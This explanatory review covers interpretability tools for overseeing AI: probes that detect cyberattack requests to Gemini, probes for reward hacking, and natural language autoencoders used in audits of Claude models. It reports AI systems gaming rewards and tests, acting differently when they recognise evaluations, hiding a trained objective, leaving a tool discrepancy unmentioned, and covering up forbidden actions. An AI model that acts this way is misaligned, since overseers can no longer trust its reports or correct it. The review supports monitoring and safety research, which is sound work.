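A company that offers a language model to the public may want to check every prompt for signs of misuse. Having a second language model read them all could double the running costs. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations the first model has already computed. People investigating one strange reply may not know what to look for, but they have only a few transcripts to study, so they can use far more computing power on each activation.

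### Detecting misuse of Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the results for the probes it now uses on Gemini. The researchers recorded activations at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

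They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which software code surrounded the request. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones.

Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. A 300-token prompt that contains a 200-token harmful request has an average score of 2.3. A 900,000-token prompt that contains the same request has an average score of −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

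Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution but increases false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, a 300-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.03% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

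score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), summing over the ten tokens that end at t.

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a weight that the probe calculates from the token's activation, as in the attention probes that Kantamneni and colleagues compared with SAEs.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Attacks disguised as stories missed (%) | Overall weighted error (%) |
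|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

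Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations did not fit in the chips' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. The ten-token windows gave nearly the same overall error with only short training prompts.

Changing the probe's design lowered test loss much more than trying different random starting weights. Typical loss fell from 0.064 for the averaging linear probe to 0.025 for the best design, while choosing the best of 100 sets of starting weights usually lowered it by only about 0.003. Kramár and colleagues conclude that good performance across different kinds of prompt also requires varied training data. Their data included harmless security questions and conversations that become malicious only after several turns, but the selected probe still missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks in the test.

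The overall error depends heavily on the researchers' weights, which count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This makes sense if attacks are rare. If 100 of a million short prompts were attacks, the selected probe's error rates imply that it would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts. But with these weights, a probe can have an overall error of 2.64% while missing 42.5% of the attacks disguised as stories. At one point the paper claims that a variant of this probe outperforms all the language models tested, but in its main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower overall errors.

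A cascade uses the probe to classify clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash outperformed it, although the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably.

### Detecting reward hacking

AI developers also want to monitor their own models for behaviour such as reward hacking during training and testing. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut, such as copying an answer key, instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour. It reports hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks of tasks that take many steps.

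Those rates depend on what counts as a hack. Goodfire's description includes copying remembered solutions, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model could do either of the last two and still solve the task honestly. If such cases count as hacks, the reported rate partly measures test awareness, and a probe trained on the same labels could learn to detect test awareness rather than cheating.

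Goodfire found its internal signal by taking the difference of means on simple, synthetic code examples. Its researchers then looked for internet text that strongly activated this direction, to check what it represented. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a map-making system that hid information to cheat at its task. These passages suggest that the direction generalises beyond code. But they only describe cheating, so the direction may respond to cheating as a topic, much as some deception probes respond to deception as a topic. A good hard negative would be an example in which a model considers a shortcut, rejects it and solves the task properly.

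Goodfire says the probes catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning, and that they work well beyond their training data. Its summary gives no figures for either claim, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable. OpenAI has since made Goodfire one of four outside assessors, and Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the two companies have also discussed an acquisition or partnership.

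### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has developed a broader method that describes an activation in ordinary language, without a list of properties to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) built from two language models. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation.

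Both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers insert an activation h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's vector, and the verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and calculates an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖².

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), and the verbaliser writes two descriptions. The reconstructor turns the first into (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.08, and the second into (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.8. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first. At the same time, ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to h.

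Before training, the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarise what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these summaries, which usually brought explained variance to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

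NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read longer transcripts in full.

### Accurate reconstruction, false descriptions

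Training rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a recipe" whenever the model is processing a test, and the reconstructor learns to turn "a recipe" into the right activation. The reconstruction error would be zero even though every description was false.

In early experiments without the summaries, some NLAs started writing garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code in the final NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the words seem to carry most of the information through their ordinary meaning.

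A description can still contain false details. One NLA generated the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source. This mistake may have little effect on reconstruction if the reconstructor produces a similar activation for any source from that period. It may even help, since deleting false claims related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, though less than deleting true ones.

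The NLAs made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Broad claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes instead of trusting individual claims.

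They could check these claims by reading the input text, but that doesn't work for statements about what a model suspects or intends. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate behaviour it could not explain. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

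The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples were much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone.

In another case, researchers required Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

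Researchers can also test an NLA's description by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered along a random direction. This is evidence that the description captured something about the reward that could affect the answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

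### Unspoken test awareness

One of Anthropic's safety tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 refused and never wrote that it suspected a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a second language model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's written output never showed awareness of being tested. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant, both about designing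 evaluations.

These percentages are shares of flagged transcripts, not measures of how strongly the model believes it is in a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even a 0.1% chance of a false mention in each would falsely flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses openly. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a reply of several thousand tokens.

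The researchers also tested the measure by steering the model. Steering towards test awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept when someone adds it, but not that the concept was present before steering.

More realistic prompts are a better check because they change the input instead of the activations. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations tested, though some differences were too small to distinguish from noise. However, the published example turns a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual chat message, so it also changes the layout that misled Devbunova's probe. The results support comparisons between sets of prompts more than they support any single percentage.

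### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden objective they already knew, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from the auditing game that Marks and colleagues devised. The model's training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so.

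An AI agent then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. NLAs also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in either case.

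The advantage disappeared when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. Agents often found these documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA was nearly a distraction. NLAs also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

This benchmark is stronger evidence that NLAs help auditors than that their descriptions are faithful to the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its parameters already contained knowledge of the Oxford study, and it might mention the study even if the activation did not encode it. That could still be useful in this audit, because the goal was to find out what the model had learned. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether such mentions come from the activations or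 from the verbaliser's parameters.

The result also depended on the layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often named specific biases but did not mention reward models. In a new audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to use.

### The laboratories' priorities

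In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that it expects to matter for making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks that stand in for that larger goal. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something more complicated only if these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to limit the time they spend and then test their findings on a proxy task.

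*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of this approach. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a test-awareness direction from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda argues that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

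Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

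Developers measure what happens inside models partly because they can learn less from what newer models write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also need to investigate why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

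One objection to judging research by proxy tasks is that a good score may not reflect the behaviour the task was meant to measure. For example, a developer who used Sonnet 4.5's perfect score to compare training methods could have rewarded test awareness instead of good behaviour. The 8% figure may also be misleading, because steering can itself cause misbehaviour that would not occur in ordinary use.

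DeepMind's researchers recommend using a proxy task only if success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the real goal. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires some idea of how a model could score well for the wrong reason. With Sonnet 4.5, researchers already suspected that the model might recognise when it was being tested, so they could look for this. For less familiar problems, they may need open-ended research, which is the hardest kind to judge by a proxy task. DeepMind and Anthropic both still allow for such research, and Anthropic's new priorities include basic research on how models think and generalise.
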